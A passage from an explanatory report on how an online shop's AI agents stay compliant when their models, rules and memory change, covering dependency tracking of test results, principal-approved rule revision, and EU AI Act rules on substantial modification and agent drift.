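| Notes in prose | 0.270 | 0.971 |
| No record | 0.286 | 1.000 |

The smaller model, Haiku, did better with EA-Graph in all seven repositories. Sonnet could usually work out the answer itself, and its results showed no significant difference with or without EA-Graph. Hsu and colleagues ran each combination only once, and real repositories are messier than their artificial ones. Agents that knew what to withdraw could also still make careless changes. One Haiku session correctly identified every doubtful function, then broke the program, and its score fell from 520 out of 576 tests to 0.

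A method that tracked whole files instead of small items would have flagged about 88 of the 96 functions as doubtful, when only about 17 were. The level of detail matters in the shop's trace matrix too. If the matrix lists the test of 200 withdrawal messages as depending on "the prompt", every change to the agent's greeting makes the test obsolete.

That is probably right for a language model, since a change anywhere in the prompt can affect how it reads a message. But the proof about the gate depends on the gate's rules and the meaning of `paid`, and a new greeting changes neither. The shop can therefore keep the proof and repeat the test.

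A rented language model fits the "unprovable" category well. If the supplier announces a new version but does not publish the weights, the shop knows that its test is out of date and cannot tell from the model's content whether the result still holds, so it has to run the test again. If the supplier changes the model without announcing it, or the shop forgets to record a dependency, no hash changes and the system reports nothing. Only regular tests, like ProbeID's probes, protect against unrecorded changes.

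### Changing the rules

A change in the rules can invalidate results that still hold when the agent's model changes. Suppose the shop has shortened its fraud hold so that it ends after day 9, and the legislator then shortens the repayment deadline from 14 days to 10. The rules are still consistent, because a payment on day 10 satisfies both. But a transfer can arrive the same day or take up to three days, so the agent must request it on day 10 or later to be sure of respecting the hold, and by day 7 to be sure of meeting the deadline. No date does both, so the shop has to shorten the hold again. A hold that ends after day 6 would work, because a transfer requested on day 7 arrives by day 10.

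Even deleting a rule can create a conflict. Suppose the shop forbids the agent to pay a refund within 7 days of a password reset, or to reset a customer's password within 14 days of a withdrawal notice. A manager deletes the ban on resets because it locks customers out of their accounts. The agent can now reset a password on day 10 while a refund is still unpaid, which blocks the refund until day 17, after the 14-day refund deadline. Before the deletion, the check for situational conflicts did not report this case because any run that reached it had already broken the ban on resets.

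Someone must also have the authority to make the change. Li and colleagues call this person or institution the *principal*. They distinguish clarifying a goal, which only supplies information, from revising it, which needs the principal's approval. The principal is the shop's manager for the fraud hold and the legislator for Article 13. A language model may detect that a rule works badly and draft a better one, but its draft is only advice until the principal adopts it. From then on, the shop judges the agent by the new rule.

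Research covers parts of this process. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* is about changing the priorities between rules without changing the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues propose a drone monitor whose rules people can change during use. Li and colleagues list as an open question whether an authorised revision takes effect in a system already running. This is difficult for the refund agent because its memory may contain a note that refunds are due in 14 days, and some customers will have withdrawn before the new deadline came into force. The timer should choose the deadline from the date of each notice and the law's transitional provisions, without relying on the language model's memory.

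### When a change requires a new assessment

Under the EU's AI Act, some changes to high-risk systems have legal consequences. The shop's recruitment agent is high-risk, but the refund agent is not.

Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change, after the system has gone on the market or into service, that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4* reproduces, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same organisation keeps using the system.

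Suppose the supplier replaces the language model behind the recruitment agent. Schnurr (2026) discusses a nearly identical case in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* and concludes that whether the check still holds depends on what was anticipated in the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. A new language model is likely to alter the agent's decisions much more than a new operating system would, so the provider should not assume the swap is minor.

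The provider could plan for the swap by stating in its first assessment that a new model may enter service only if it passes the same tests on paired applications and reaches the same accuracy for each group of applicants. Article 43(4) contains an exception for changes that the provider has fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation, but it covers only systems that continue to learn after release. Replacing the model with a supplier's new one is not obviously a case of the system learning. The provider may not need the exception, though, because the definition in Article 3(23) leaves out planned changes.

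The Act does not specify how exact such a plan has to be. If "we may use any newer model" were enough, providers could avoid almost every new assessment. Schnurr points out that the provider can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when he wrote in June 2026.

A planned change to one system can also cause an unplanned change in another. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one system estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient's condition. The provider of the first system recalibrates it within a plan that its assessment covered. The alarm system now receives estimates with a different meaning and may perform worse, although nobody has modified it. Of the five kinds of change, this is a change of model for the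 first system and a change of environment for the second.

### Can an agent that drifts comply at all?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* applies the definition of substantial modification to changes that happen while an agent runs. Choosing among documented tools or using information from the current conversation is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and tested it. Continued training on data from use may be one. The hardest case is an agent that gradually develops new patterns of behaviour, for example through its memory. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced, mainly because of the Act's requirements for logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release.

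The word "currently" is wrong. The paper calls these requirements "already binding", but when it appeared in April 2026 they did not yet apply to recruitment systems, and they now will not apply until December 2027.

The substance of the conclusion has better support. Article 12 requires logs that help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its life, and Article 72 requires the provider to collect data and evaluate whether the system still complies. A provider that cannot detect changes in its agent's behaviour can hardly meet any of these requirements.

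But no article mentions drift or requires the provider to explain every change. Suppose the provider tests a copy of the live agent, including its memory, on the same 1,000 applications every week, and the copy's accuracy falls from 95 to 91 per cent. The provider has detected the change and can withdraw the agent, even if nobody can say which memory caused the change. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy and traceability suited to the system's purpose, and these weekly tests might well be enough. The conclusion is therefore convincing for drift that the provider cannot detect, but too strong if "untraceable" includes drift that the provider can measure but not explain.

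*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that the provider regularly save versions of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, and set limits beyond which a reassessment begins. It also says there are no mature methods yet for evaluating drift in groups of agents, so a provider of such a group would have more difficulty than the shop with its single recruitment agent.

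Gradual drift is also a problem because the law is written for changes that happen on a particular day. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product rules, a software update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's functions or performance in an unforeseen way and alters or increases the risk, and the modified product then goes on the market or into service. An agent whose memory grows a little every day never has such a release. The provider therefore has to decide how much accumulated change counts as substantial, for instance a fall of two percentage points in accuracy for any group of applicants. It should write that limit into the first assessment, before it has a reason to prefer a more generous one.
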